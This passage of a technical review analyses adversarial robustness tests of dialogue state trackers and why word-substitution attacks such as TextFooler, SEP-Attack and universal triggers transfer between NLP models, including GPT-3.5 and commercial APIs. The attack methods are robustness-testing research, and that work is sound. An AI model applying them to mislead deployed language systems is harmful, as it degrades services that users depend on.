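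The judges also compared each utterance with the goal of a single turn, but joint goal accuracy depends on the accumulated state. The rule for updating that state reconstructs the earlier state by removing the turn's slot-value pairs from the state after the turn, which loses any value the turn replaced. Suppose a user asked for the centre and now switches to the north. Removing "north" leaves no area, so if CoCo also drops the area from the new goal, the label contains no area even though the request for the centre still stands. Any tracker that correctly returns "centre" would be marked wrong, so every competent tracker would appear to fail on the same cases. Such cases are probably uncommon.

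### What the three trackers lose

The loss of at most two points after translation into German and back is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because predictions that became correct may offset many that became wrong. Li and colleagues also chose the paraphrases that the translation models were most confident about, which probably stay close to the original, and kept the original utterance when no paraphrase preserved the values.

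New values lowered accuracy more. Replacing values with ones that occur in the MultiWOZ test set but not in its training set lowered accuracy by up to 11.8 points. Values from outside the dataset lowered it by about 10 points more on all three trackers.

The published lists of values help to interpret these drops. The training data already cover almost every value in MultiWOZ, so the few that remain unseen are partly errors. All three unseen foods, for example, are misspellings ("europeon", "brazliian" and "weish"). The values from outside MultiWOZ are spelled correctly, but they include hotel stays of 30 to 39 nights, dates such as "april 11th" where MultiWOZ normally has weekdays, and railway stations in California. The test therefore measures how trackers handle typos and unfamiliar formats as well as new names.

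TRADE fell to 18.6% and TripPy to 35.5% on the hardest set, which combines outside values with rare slot combinations and uses value replacement as a fallback. New values could account for much of the loss, so these figures don't measure the effect of rare combinations alone.

All three trackers can be compared using the scores that Li and colleagues give for CoCo without the fallback. CoCo leaves some turns unaltered, so each tracker's accuracy has a floor, which is 13.8% for TRADE. Assuming that the other two each do at least as well as TRADE on both the unaltered turns and the rest gives a range for each. SimpleTOD's original score below is the one Dong and colleagues measured with the same code.

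| | TRADE | SimpleTOD | TripPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original utterances | 49.4% | 56.0% | 61.3% |
| Accuracy on CoCo's utterances | 26.2% | 31.6% | 42.3% |
| Points lost (calculation) | 23.2 | 24.4 | 19.0 |
| Floor | 13.8% | 13.8% to 20.4% | 13.8% to 25.7% |
| Share of the available range lost (calculation) | 65% | 58% to 69% | 40% to 53% |
| Accuracy if CoCo adds no slots | 30.4% | 36.0% | 50.4% |
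| Accuracy if CoCo changes no values | 34.1% | 40.9% | 48.3% |

TRADE and SimpleTOD lose about the same share, and TripPy loses less for every floor in the range. On the hardest set, TripPy loses 54% to 72% by the same method, compared with 87% for TRADE.

The last two rows suggest that the trackers also fail for partly different reasons. Leaving out the added slots helps TripPy most, by 8.1 points, compared with 4.2 for TRADE and 4.4 for SimpleTOD. Leaving out the changed values helps TripPy least, by 6.0 points, compared with 7.9 for TRADE and 9.3 for SimpleTOD. This pattern fits the trackers' designs. TripPy copies values from the text, so unfamiliar names are less of a problem, but it must still predict for every slot whether the user mentioned it, which is harder when the combination of slots is unusual.

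### Why this is not transfer

Li and colleagues call the effect on the three trackers "quite consistent" and take it as proof of CoCo's transferability. Salesforce's *CoCo-DST*, an online summary of the work, repeats the claim. The method does carry over, since anyone can apply CoCo unchanged to a new tracker, but the strict transfer rate is undefined without a source tracker.

The scores also don't show that the trackers fail on the same turns. On the hardest set, TRADE gets 81.4% of turns wrong and TripPy 64.5%. With error rates this high, their errors must overlap on at least 45.9% of turns, and would overlap on about 52.5% even if they were independent.

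The retraining results support the explanation that these failures come from training data. Li and colleagues added CoCo's conversations to the training set, using a separate list of new values, and TripPy's accuracy on the hardest set rose from 35.5% to 56.2%. By calculation, it regained about 80% of the accuracy it had lost, although its design had not changed. TRADE and SimpleTOD also improved. Such data should not have helped this much if the failures came mainly from how the trackers are built.

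The retraining data closely resembled the test. Its new values included bookings for 20 to 29 people, dates in March and stations such as Palo Alto, while the test had bookings for 30 to 39 people, dates in April and stations such as Irvine. The same method also generated the new utterances for both, so a tracker could have learned its style. Learning that style can't fully explain the improvement, because the retrained trackers also did better on human-written sentences in which only the values were new. But the 56.2% doesn't show how well TripPy would perform on a kind of novelty that the retraining data didn't cover.

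PromptAttack misled CoCo-trained TripPy about as often as the original TripPy, so fixing the weakness that CoCo exposes did not remove those that PromptAttack exploits. The two tests therefore seem to measure largely different things, even though both lower the accuracy of all the trackers.

### Familiar values in unfamiliar proportions

Trackers can fail even on values that are not new. In *Counterfactual Matters*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) replaced an increasing share of the values in MultiWOZ dialogues with others from the dataset's list of possible values. They changed each value throughout the dialogue and its labels, and people checked the results. They tested three trackers that generate values: TRADE; MERET, a related tracker that adds a pretrained language model; and LCDSG, from *Modeling Long Context for Task-Oriented Dialogue State Generation*.

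| Share of values selected for replacement | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 49.1% | 45.9% | 32.9% | 26.0% | 15.5% |
| MERET | 50.9% | 47.7% | 34.4% | 26.9% | 16.3% |
| LCDSG | 51.0% | 47.8% | 35.6% | 28.2% | 17.6% |

The three trackers each lose between 33.4 and 34.6 points, and their scores stay close together at every step. Someone who had crafted these dialogues on TRADE might have reported almost perfect transfer to the other two.

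Cambridge makes up 46.8% of the train departure stations in the original test set, much as in training, but only 3.7% after full replacement. The F1 score for Cambridge, which combines the share of its mentions that a tracker finds with the share of the tracker's "Cambridge" answers that are correct, falls from 0.956 to 0.321. The likely reason is that the trackers, having seen Cambridge so often in training, keep answering "Cambridge" when the user has named another station. If they still found 95% of the real mentions, an F1 of 0.321 would mean about four false "Cambridge" answers for every correct one.

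Huang and colleagues then examined TRADE's parts separately. The accuracy of the gate that decides whether a slot has a value fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%, while the accuracy of the part that produces the value fell from 89.5% to 56.8%. In the train domain, the weight p in TRADE's formula also rose, so the model relied more on its vocabulary and less on the words of the dialogue, although copying would have been safer.

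All three trackers follow TRADE's general design, so their nearly identical results can't separate the effect of shared training data from that of shared design. Labruna and Magnini (2023) help somewhat in *Addressing Domain Changes in Task-oriented Conversational Agents through Dialogue Adaptation*, where they test TripPy alongside TRADE to see what happens when a booking system's database changes, for instance because a restaurant with a new type of food opens. Adding 50% new values reduced tracker performance by about 55%. The replacements were drawn at random from BERT's ten best suggestions, so some may have fit the sentence poorly. Even so, the problem is clearly not limited to trackers that generate their values.

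### Paraphrase, noise and speech

Other tests keep the request the same but change how the user expresses it. LAUG, the toolkit presented in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (2020), provides four kinds of change without needing access to the model under test. Three correspond to the word noise, paraphrase and disfluency edits in the TripPy experiment. The fourth imitates speech recognition errors.

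Within word noise, which LAUG calls word perturbation, synonyms test whether a model can handle varied language, while random insertions and deletions test whether it can handle noise. LAUG can also replace slot values, which changes the correct answer, so it updates the label, as CoCo does. A single score for "word perturbation" therefore mixes edits that preserve the label with edits that change it.

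LAUG's paraphrases change an utterance much more than translating it into German and back does. *Know Thy Strengths* (Cho, Sankar and colleagues, 2021), which reuses LAUG's test sets to test trackers, reports that the paraphrases replace 74% of the words. LAUG's disfluencies follow the frequencies found in a collection of recorded telephone conversations. Human evaluators considered more than 97% of both kinds of edit appropriate.

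A disfluency can be a harmless "uh", or it can be a repair, in which the speaker names one value and then corrects it. In an example from Cho and colleagues, "I would like to leave from Cambridge" becomes "I would like to uh leave from London no I meant Cambridge". The correct departure is still Cambridge. Changing "leave" to "depart" would leave only one place in the sentence, and the main risk would be that the tracker misses it or puts it in the wrong slot. The repaired sentence contains two places that fit the same slot, and the tracker has to replace the first with the second.

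The difference matters most for a tracker that copies place names from the input, because the repair includes "London", which the tracker can copy. A tracker that always copied the first place name would pass every synonym test but fail every repair. One that always copied the last would pass these repairs by position alone. Adding sentences such as "from Cambridge, not London", where the first place is correct, would reveal this problem.

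Trackers probably also share a weakness on repairs, in which speakers correct something they have just said. The MultiWOZ crowdworkers typed their messages and could fix a mistake before sending it, so the training data probably contain few repairs. Because repairs contain competing values, they are a poor control in a transfer experiment for an attack meant to avoid such values, and a tester should report them separately from simple hesitations. The check on altered utterances also needs adjusting, since a program that discards every sentence with a competing value would remove all the repairs.

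### How tracker designs compare

Cho and colleagues combined tests of this kind in a toolkit called CheckDST. Their score, consistent joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns that a tracker gets right both before and after the change. It avoids the problem of recoveries, because a turn that was wrong at first can't count. It also gives the flip rate directly, provided that both scores cover the same turns:

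flip rate = 1 − (consistent joint goal accuracy / joint goal accuracy on original utterances)

Cho and colleagues trained each tracker five times from different random starts on MultiWOZ 2.3. Two of the trackers, TripPy and ConvBERT-DG, copy values. ConvBERT-DG is a version of TripPy whose BERT encoder had further training on more than 70 million conversations. The other three write out the belief state as SimpleTOD does, but start from the language model BART. To test unseen names, Cho and colleagues scrambled the letters, so that Cambridge became "mbadgceir", and expected the tracker to return the scrambled form. The last three columns of the table are flip rates calculated from the published medians.

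| Tracker | Design | Accuracy on original utterances | Paraphrase | Disfluency | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | copies | 62.3% | 42% | 56% | 74% |
| ConvBERT-DG | copies | 62.0% | 42% | 52% | 74% |
| BART-DST | generates | 52.5% | 18% | 30% | 81% |
| SOLOIST | generates | 54.8% | 19% | 30% | 80% |
| MUPPET-DST | generates | 54.9% | 17% | 29% | 86% |

The copying trackers are more accurate on ordinary dialogues and somewhat better with unseen names, but their predictions flip about twice as often under paraphrase and disfluency. The differences in consistent accuracy are several times larger than the variation between training runs. They can't be attributed to design alone, because the two groups also start from different pretrained models. However, the extra dialogue training in ConvBERT-DG only helped a little with disfluency, so more pretraining on conversations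 is not enough to eliminate the differences.

The CheckDST results conflict with the TripPy experiment, where TripPy was the robust tracker. Under paraphrase and disfluency, the generating trackers in CheckDST flip at rates similar to SimpleTOD's in the TripPy experiment, but TripPy's rates are six to seven and a half times higher in CheckDST than in that experiment.

The number of turns altered may explain the difference in TripPy's results. Dong and colleagues used Li and colleagues' code, which is built to replace only the latest utterance. If the CheckDST test sets alter every user turn, TripPy's early errors will carry over into later turns. The experiments also used different label versions and cleaning rules, and nobody has tested which of these differences is responsible. Until someone does, it is safest to describe TripPy as robust to the edits in Dong and colleagues' setup, not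 as robust in general.

The scrambled names also show that one type of failure can have several causes. Cho and colleagues looked at names that an early version of each tracker had handled correctly and the final version had not. In more than 80% of these cases, the final versions of the copying trackers returned "none", although the text to copy was there. The generating trackers returned nothing in about 60% of cases and a wrong value in the rest, such as "osjkal" for the restaurant "osdi jkal". A count of shared errors would count two empty answers as the same error, even though one tracker did not copy the name and the other failed to generate it.

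Both kinds of tracker became less robust as training went on. After the second pass through the data, accuracy on ordinary dialogues kept rising, while scores on altered dialogues levelled off or fell. Two copies of the same tracker can therefore differ in robustness just because one trained for longer. A same-design baseline should use the same rule to decide when in training to save each copy, and a transfer report should state that rule.

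### When to test without a source tracker

Tests built without a source model are better for comparing trackers, because they are not fitted to any one tracker and every team can use the same fixed set. The comparison should report a separate score for each kind of test. Among the five trackers in CheckDST, TripPy ranks first on scrambled names and joint last on paraphrase, so an average would mainly reflect how many tests of each kind the tester had included.

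These tests also suit an operator who expects a particular change. If the restaurants in the database will change, replacing values tests the effect directly. The replacement values should come from the real service, since a tracker for weekend breaks does not need to understand a stay of 35 nights. If customers will speak instead of type, disfluencies and recognition errors are more relevant than any attack. When a test reveals a weakness, its method can often supply training data to correct it, as CoCo did for TripPy, but the tester then needs a different test to find out whether the improvement extends further.

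Testing whether access to one tracker makes it easier to mislead another requires utterances crafted against the first. A test built without a source model can show in advance which targets are fragile, but it can't measure this effect, however many trackers fail it. A set like CoCo's also can't replace the matched control, because CoCo changes the request and its correct answer.

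## What makes text attacks transfer

No published experiment isolates why edits crafted on one tracker also mislead another. The evidence on causes comes almost entirely from classifiers, which read one text and choose one label from a short list. A tracker reads a whole conversation, fills up to 30 slots and may reuse its earlier answers, so a cause that matters a lot for classifiers may matter less for trackers. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* that most work on transfer concerns images rather than text.

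### One factor at a time in 63 classifiers

Yuan and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate the causes. They trained 63 classifiers on each of two datasets: AG News, which sorts news items into four topics, and MR, a set of movie reviews labelled positive or negative. Sixty of the classifiers combine ten networks with six kinds of input. The networks are LSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text in order), LSTMs that read in both directions, and CNNs (which look at short runs of neighbouring words), each at several depths. The inputs are:

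- whole words, with random starting vectors or with one of three sets of pretrained vectors (GloVe, word2vec and fastText);
- single characters;
- words and characters together, processed by ELMo, a pretrained network that gives a word different vectors in different sentences.

The remaining three classifiers are BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT.

The team used two attacks, PWWS, which greedily replaces one word at a time, and GA, a genetic algorithm that combines and selects sets of replacements. Both replaced words with WordNet synonyms of the same part of speech. For each source classifier, the team attacked 1,000 test texts, randomly chose 500 of the successful edits and ran them through the other classifiers. They varied one factor at a time and compared each transfer rate with the target's same-design baseline. The table shows the average difference from that baseline.

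| What differs between source and target | AG News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG News, GA | MR, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 0.286 | 0.285 | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| Architecture | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| Word embeddings | 0.085 | 0.114 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Depth | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.011 |

The order is the same in all four columns, which is good evidence for the ranking. The sizes of the gaps vary much more, and those under GA are four to eleven times smaller. A small gap can mean that the edits mislead nearly every model, or that they mislead hardly any, including the one that matches the target. Either way, the effect of a factor depends on the attack, so we should not expect a difference in tokenisation to reduce PromptAttack's transfer by 29 points.

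The tokenisation result also has limited scope. Only the BERT family splits words into fragments, and it differs from the other classifiers in architecture and pretraining too, so the controlled comparison must be mainly between word and character tokenisation. TripPy and SimpleTOD both use fragments, though from different sets. The experiment provides little evidence about this smaller difference.

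One of the team's examples suggests why tokenisation matters so much. They replaced "Storage" in a news headline with eight synonyms and measured how much each one lowered the classifier's score for the correct topic. In all twelve word-based models shown, "entrepot", "storehouse", "reposition", "warehousing" and "repositing" had exactly the same effect. Probably none of these words was in the models' vocabulary, so each became the same "unknown" symbol. A rare synonym then works like a deletion in every word-based model with a similar vocabulary. Character-based models still receive the word's spelling, and BERT receives the word in fragments.

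Of the three trackers, only TRADE takes whole words, so it is the most exposed to this problem. But PromptAttack would cause the problem less often than an attack that draws on WordNet, because BERT tends to produce common words.

### BERT as a source and as a target

Transfer between two classifiers can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Yuan and colleagues report these rates for AG News under PWWS:

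| Edits crafted on | Tested on LSTMs | Tested on CNNs | Tested on the BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 0.448 | 0.353 | 0.190 |
| CNNs | 0.343 | 0.442 | 0.169 |
| BERT family | 0.357 | 0.348 | 0.396 |

Edits crafted on LSTMs misled the BERT family at a rate of 0.190, and edits crafted on the BERT family misled LSTMs at 0.357. The BERT family is harder to mislead, but that explains only part of the difference. Calculated as a share of the rate at which edits transfer between models within the target family, the rate is 48% for the LSTM edits and 80% for the BERT edits.

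In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) test an attack called TextFooler. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much the source model relies on it, then replaces the most important words with near-synonyms until the predicted label changes. They conclude that edits crafted on BERT, their most accurate model, transfer best. Yuan and colleagues appear to disagree, concluding that edits crafted on BERT transfer slightly worse than those crafted on other models.

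Their own figures largely resolve the conflict. The fair comparison keeps the target model fixed and changes only the source model. The percentages below are the target's accuracy on the altered texts, so a lower percentage means more transfer. In the entailment task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Target | Edits from the other non-BERT model | Edits from BERT |
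|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | WordCNN | 74.9% | 84.1% |
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | WordLSTM | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | InferSent | 49.4% | 58.2% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | ESIM | 62.7% | 54.6% |

BERT is the better source in only one of the four comparisons. In Yuan and colleagues' results, the BERT family ranks second of three outside sources against every other architecture, so "slightly worse" is a little too negative. Both experiments therefore suggest that BERT is a hard target for transferred attacks but only an average source of them.

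The two studies measure different things, though. Yuan and colleagues averaged over many models, while Jin and colleagues tested one copy of each and had no baseline for transfer between models of the same design. BERT scored 90.2% on movie reviews edited to fool the CNN and 90.9% on ordinary reviews, so very little may have transferred.

Edits made against a robust model may transfer partly because they change more words. TextFooler stops once the source model gives a wrong answer, so it has to change more words when the source is harder to fool. On the movie reviews, it changed 3.5% of words for the CNN, 5.1% for the LSTM and 6.1% for BERT. The amount of editing can't be the whole explanation, because the percentages on the entailment task were nearly equal (18.0% to 18.5%), yet edits from ESIM lowered BERT's accuracy to 59.3%, compared with 67.7% for edits from InferSent.

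Transfer was stronger on the entailment task than on the movie reviews, and changes in meaning may partly explain this. Human labels for the original and altered texts agreed for 92% of short movie reviews from MR but only 85% of entailment examples. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running" becoming "a girl is running", which no longer follows from a sentence about a kid. Requests to a booking system are also short, and one word can decide the answer, so dialogue state tracking is probably more like the entailment task than like classifying long reviews.

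The direction of the asymmetry can even reverse within one task. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, looked for universal triggers, which are phrases that mislead a classifier when placed in front of any text. A text generator proposed fluent phrases, and the attack adjusted the generator's input to increase the source's loss. The drops in accuracy on movie-review sentences were:

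| | Positive sentences | Negative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers from the LSTM, tested on BERT | 13.9 points | 51.2 points |
| Triggers from BERT, tested on the LSTM | 41.3 points | 25.3 points |

The simple averages are almost equal, at 32.6 and 33.3 points. Each figure may depend heavily on the particular phrase, so the reversal doesn't establish a general difference between BERT and LSTMs. But it shows that averaging over labels can hide large, opposite differences. A tracker has many more possible outputs than a sentiment classifier, and transfer that looks symmetrical in joint goal accuracy could be stronger in one direction for place names and in the other for times.

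### Shortcuts in the training data

Two models that learned from the same texts may rely on the same accidental patterns. If "toilet" happens to appear only in negative reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones, a classifier can use the words as evidence of the reviewer's opinion, and swapping them may change its answer. This example comes from Yuan and colleagues, who turned such swaps into general rules:

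1. They replaced one word at a time in the training texts with each of its synonyms.
2. They recorded how far each swap moved the combined score of six classifiers away from the correct label, and averaged the results for each swap.
3. To attack a new text, they applied the strongest rules first, up to a limit of 30% of the words, without consulting any model.

Three texts altered in this way misled all 63 classifiers. In one of them, "Nortel Networks Corp." became "Nortel Web Corp." and "senior executives" became "senior administrators". The rules did not mislead every classifier on every text, but their success rates were high. The team also built simpler rules from word counts alone, based on how strongly each word was associated with each label in the training data.

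| Success rate | All 63 models | LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, rules from six classifiers | 69.0% | 75.9% | 75.1% | 33.0% |
| AG News, rules from word counts | 39.6% | 45.1% | 39.7% | 19.7% |
| MR, rules from six classifiers | 87.7% | 95.3% | 89.1% | 58.3% |
| MR, rules from word counts | 79.0% | 87.3% | 84.3% | 45.1% |

The word-count rules are the best evidence for the shortcut explanation. They were written without using any model, so their successes reflect failures that the classifiers share, not transfer from one model to another. They still achieve 57% of the other rules' success rate on AG News and 90% on the movie reviews in MR. On MR, an attacker who has the training data therefore gains little from also having six classifiers.

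The figures probably overstate the effect of shortcuts. Replacing up to 30% of the words with arbitrary synonyms would also cause errors, and the experiment has no control for this. Some rules also change a review's meaning. One replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews, which makes them less positive to a human reader too.

BERT learned from the same texts, but the rules misled it far less often, which suggests that shared data alone is not enough for an attack to transfer. Not every pretrained model was this resistant on every task. When the team repeated the procedure for entailment, the rules misled XLNet, another pretrained model, 68.4% of the time, and two models without such pretraining 72.4% and 73.8% of the time. None of the three models had been used to produce the rules.

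Attacks can also transfer between models trained on different texts. Song and colleagues trained one LSTM on short review sentences and another on full IMDB reviews. Triggers crafted on one lowered the other's accuracy by 18 to 34 points. Both datasets contain opinions about films, so the two models could have learned similar shortcuts. By analogy, a tracker trained on a different set of restaurant bookings might share weaknesses with one trained on MultiWOZ.

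The tendency to predict "Cambridge" when the user names another station is probably a shortcut of this kind. A tester could look for others by counting which words tend to appear around each slot's values in the MultiWOZ training data and replacing those words without querying a tracker. If these edits flipped predictions on as many turns as PromptAttack does, the source tracker would add little to the attack.

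### Shared pretraining

Pretraining can make a model harder to mislead, as it seems to do for BERT on AG News. But when source and target use the same pretrained network, they may also share its weaknesses. The clearest sign of this in the classifier results comes from ELMo. Edits crafted on ELMo models misled other ELMo models at a rate of 0.679, even though these models included both LSTMs and CNNs. The next best source for the same targets was the BERT family, at 0.408. The ELMo models are also the only ones that take both words and characters as input, which may explain some of the difference.

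Sharing only word vectors had a weaker and less consistent effect. Models with GloVe vectors were easier to mislead with edits from other GloVe models (0.503) than with edits from other word-based models (0.389 to 0.442). For models with word2vec vectors, edits from other word2vec models (0.472) were slightly less effective than edits from GloVe or fastText models (0.489 and 0.482). Sharing a network that processes whole sentences therefore seems to matter more than sharing word vectors.

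*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) similarly finds that shared pretraining is strongly associated with transfer between systems that detect manipulated images. It does not establish whether the pattern persists when the detectors are trained from new random starts. The finding also may not apply to text, because pixels allow much finer changes than words do.

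Two models that start from the same pretrained network can end up with different weaknesses because of their later training. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained ten models to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. Each model learned from 600 examples of its target task, but some first learned from 12,000 examples of a related task. The team created new attacks for each model with TextFooler and a second method, so "transfer" in the title refers to reusing what a model has learned, not to edits that carry over from one model to another.

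The earlier training raised the average attack success rate in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and target task. For BERT on gender bias, it rose from 43.6% to 55.8%, while ordinary accuracy improved slightly. The paper concludes that larger models are less affected, but there are exceptions, including RoBERTa-large on political bias, where success rose from 35.5% to 47.4%.

So two trackers in a transfer test can start from the same network and still differ in fragility. A tracker with extra training on other conversations needs its own baseline, using a second tracker of the same design that went through the same training stages. CoCo-trained TripPy showed no such increase under PromptAttack, but its extra conversations were for the same task and closely resembled the originals.

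### Reliance on a few words

A classifier that bases its answer on two or three words should be easy to mislead, and edits to those words should transfer to any other model that relies on them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that one reason for BERT's resistance is that it relies on more words. In an example headline about computer storage and HP's earnings, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol and measured the drop in the score for the correct topic. Most models relied mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP", while models in the BERT family relied on a wider range of words.

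This evidence comes from one headline, and the drops may also be small for BERT because it was very confident about that headline regardless of its wording. TextFooler has to change more words to mislead BERT, which fits the explanation better, but a model could also require more changes because it interprets the synonyms correctly.

Another result from Jin and colleagues shows that BERT does not rely on all words equally. They let TextFooler choose words to replace at random instead of by importance, keeping the number of changes the same:

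| BERT's accuracy | Original texts | Important words replaced | Random words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

Which words the attack replaces makes a very large difference, so BERT must depend on some words far more than on others. BERT still lost about 30 points on SNLI when the words were selected at random, but this is not an unguided control, because the attack used BERT's scores to pick the replacements. BERT lost 22 points on edits transferred from InferSent and 30 on edits transferred from ESIM. Without a fully unguided control, we can't tell how much of that loss depended on those source models.

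For trackers, a tester would have to make the measurement separately for each slot. In "a train arriving at 10:15", the predicted arrival time may depend on "arriving" and "10:15", while another slot's value depends on different words. The tester could mask each word in turn, record the change in the probability of each correct value, and compare the results between trackers. If TripPy and SimpleTOD both relied on "arriving", an edit to that word should transfer better than an edit to a word that only TripPy relied on. That edit would also be more likely to change the meaning of the request, as the altered train request showed.

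### Attacks crafted on several models

An edit can fail to transfer because it fits one source model too closely. In image attacks, Gu and colleagues describe a method that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step of the search, which improves transfer but slightly reduces success on the source model. Text attacks more often use several source models. Yuan and colleagues found that edits crafted on an ensemble generally transferred better than edits crafted on a single model, though the gains were smaller beyond six models.

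In *SEP-Attack*, Liu and colleagues develop this idea further. They target three classifiers from a pool of BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN, and craft the edits for each target on the other four models. The attack weights these four models in several different ways. It first changes more words than the limit allows, then undoes the least useful changes until at most 15% of the text differs, and repeats the process. Finally, it ranks the candidates by how well they survive further small changes of wording and sends up to ten to the target. The attack succeeds if any one of them fools the target.

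For the language models and the two commercial services, the sources were ALBERT, RoBERTa, the LSTM and the CNN. The success rates were:

| Target | MR | AG News | Yelp reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |
| LSTM | 78.5% | 63.2% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CNN | 75.9% | 63.7% | 82.9% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | – | 38.7% | 65.0% | – |
| Mistral-7B | – | 41.6% | 72.9% | – |
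| GPT-3.5 | – | 32.3% | 64.4% | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 64.1% | – |
| Google Cloud | – | – | 75.3% | – |

The rates near 100% come from long reviews. An IMDB review averages 215 words, so a 15% limit allows about 32 changes, compared with three in a 20-word MR review. A user utterance in a booking dialogue has even less room for edits that preserve the request. The ten candidates also raise the rates, but the results don't show by how much.

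An earlier ensemble attack, which used TextFooler, misled BERT on only 12.7% of AG News texts, compared with 58.8% for the new attack. The new attack still reached 57.3% when random source weights replaced its carefully varied ones, and 58.4% without the final ranking, so these two features can't explain most of the improvement. It probably comes from the more thorough search and, if the earlier attack produced only one candidate per text, the additional attempts.

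Liu and colleagues also retested the replacement rules, and the results give the shortcut explanation some support. On Yelp reviews, the rules misled the three classifiers 43% to 53% of the time, but the language models only 12% to 22%. Presumably the classifiers had learned accidental patterns in the dataset that the language models had not. The gap was small on AG News, where the rules misled the classifiers 22% to 24% of the time and the language models 16% to 20%. The language models are also far larger than the classifiers, so their lower rates can't be attributed to training data alone.

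### Transfer between dialogue generators

Models that write conversational replies are the closest published case to a tracker that writes out its belief state. *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023; a different team from CoCo's) tested DialoGPT, BART and T5 with an attack called DGSlow. It changes up to five words in the latest utterance and leaves the earlier conversation alone. The aim is to make the reply longer and less like a reference reply, partly by lowering the probability of the end-of-text marker.

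The team used each of the three models to craft text edits, then tested those edits on the other two. The conversations were about personal experiences. The quality score below is the average of three standard measures of overlap with the reference reply.

| Tested on | Crafted on | Success rate | Reply length, before and after | Quality score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | BART | 55.8% | 14.5 → 20.4 | 11.3 → 9.3 |
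| DialoGPT | T5 | 47.5% | 14.5 → 19.0 | 11.3 → 9.6 |
| BART | DialoGPT | 67.3% | 14.7 → 25.7 | 10.0 → 9.8 |
| BART | T5 | 63.9% | 14.7 → 24.7 | 10.0 → 9.6 |
| T5 | DialoGPT | 47.3% | 15.2 → 23.9 | 9.8 → 9.8 |
| T5 | BART | 52.5% | 15.2 → 24.2 | 9.8 → 9.8 |

High success rates do not necessarily show strong transfer, because any fall in the quality score counts as a success, however small, provided the altered utterance stays similar enough to the original. If the edits only changed the score at random, about half would succeed. T5's success rates are close to half, and its average quality barely changed. On this evidence, the edits did not reliably make T5's replies less accurate.

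The increase in reply length is more convincing, since replies grew by between 31% and 75% in all six pairings. An unguided control would still be useful, because unusual wording might lengthen replies even without guidance from a source model. All three generators end a reply by producing a marker, so the attack can exploit the same feature in each. SimpleTOD also has to determine when its belief state is complete. TripPy makes a separate prediction for every slot and has no such marker, so an attack on output length could not transfer to it.

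### What the causes predict for trackers

PromptAttack's results on TripPy, SimpleTOD and TRADE don't show which cause was responsible, because the targets differ from TripPy in tokenisation, pretraining, architecture and output. A high transfer rate could mean that shared training data outweighed these differences or that the differences matter little.

The untested directions could help. The table gives predictions, not results, and every row except the one on output extrapolates from classifiers. "Higher" and "lower" refer to the errors that guidance adds beyond a matched control, as a share of what edits from the target's twin would add.

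| If this factor dominates | SimpleTOD to TripPy | TRADE to TripPy | SimpleTOD to TRADE | TRADE to SimpleTOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation: fragments or whole words | higher | lower | lower | lower |
| Architecture: transformer (the design of BERT and GPT-2) or recurrent network | higher | lower | lower | lower |
| Pretraining makes the target resistant | lower | lower | higher | lower |
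| Output: copied only, or able to generate | lower | lower | higher | higher |
| Shared training dialogues | similar | similar | similar | similar |

The row on output is the most speculative because the classifiers all choose from a fixed list of labels, so results from them can't show what happens when one model copies and another generates. The table has no row for shared pretrained weights because none of these pairs has them.

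Testing transfer only from TRADE to TripPy would be a poor way to choose between the factors, because four of them predict a low rate. A high rate would be more surprising and would point towards the shared dialogues. Transfer from SimpleTOD to TRADE is a better test, because tokenisation and architecture predict less transfer there, while pretraining and output predict more. Testing any single direction cannot separate the effects of tokenisation and architecture, because TRADE differs from the other two trackers in both.

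Pairs of trackers that differ in fewer ways would provide clearer evidence. MERET resembles TRADE but adds a pretrained language model, so edits crafted on TripPy could be tested on both. If pretraining makes a target resistant, MERET should lose less accuracy than TRADE. TripPy and ConvBERT-DG share a design but differ in how much dialogue their encoders were pretrained on. Removing SimpleTOD's pretraining would not work, because it would leave too few correct turns for an edit to flip.

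## Trackers built on large language models

TripPy, TRADE and SimpleTOD learned to track state from thousands of MultiWOZ dialogues. A general-purpose large language model such as GPT-4o can do the task from written instructions. For such a tracker, "prompt" means those instructions, not the prompt that PromptAttack uses to steer BERT.

### How a language model tracks state

The simplest trackers prompt a language model without training it on the task. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind the universal triggers) follows earlier work in giving the model a task description, a short description of each slot and the conversation so far. The model returns the slot-value pairs it finds in the latest turn, and the tracker adds them to the state from earlier turns.

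A developer can also fine-tune the model on labelled dialogues, as with SimpleTOD. *Interpretable and Robust Dialogue State Tracking via Natural Language Summarization with LLMs* (Carranza and Rojas, 2025) presents a model trained to describe the state in an ordinary sentence.

The third option is function calling, which *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) defines as a model's ability to invoke external functions or tools in response to a user's query. The developer describes each function and its arguments, which serve as slots, and the model writes the call.

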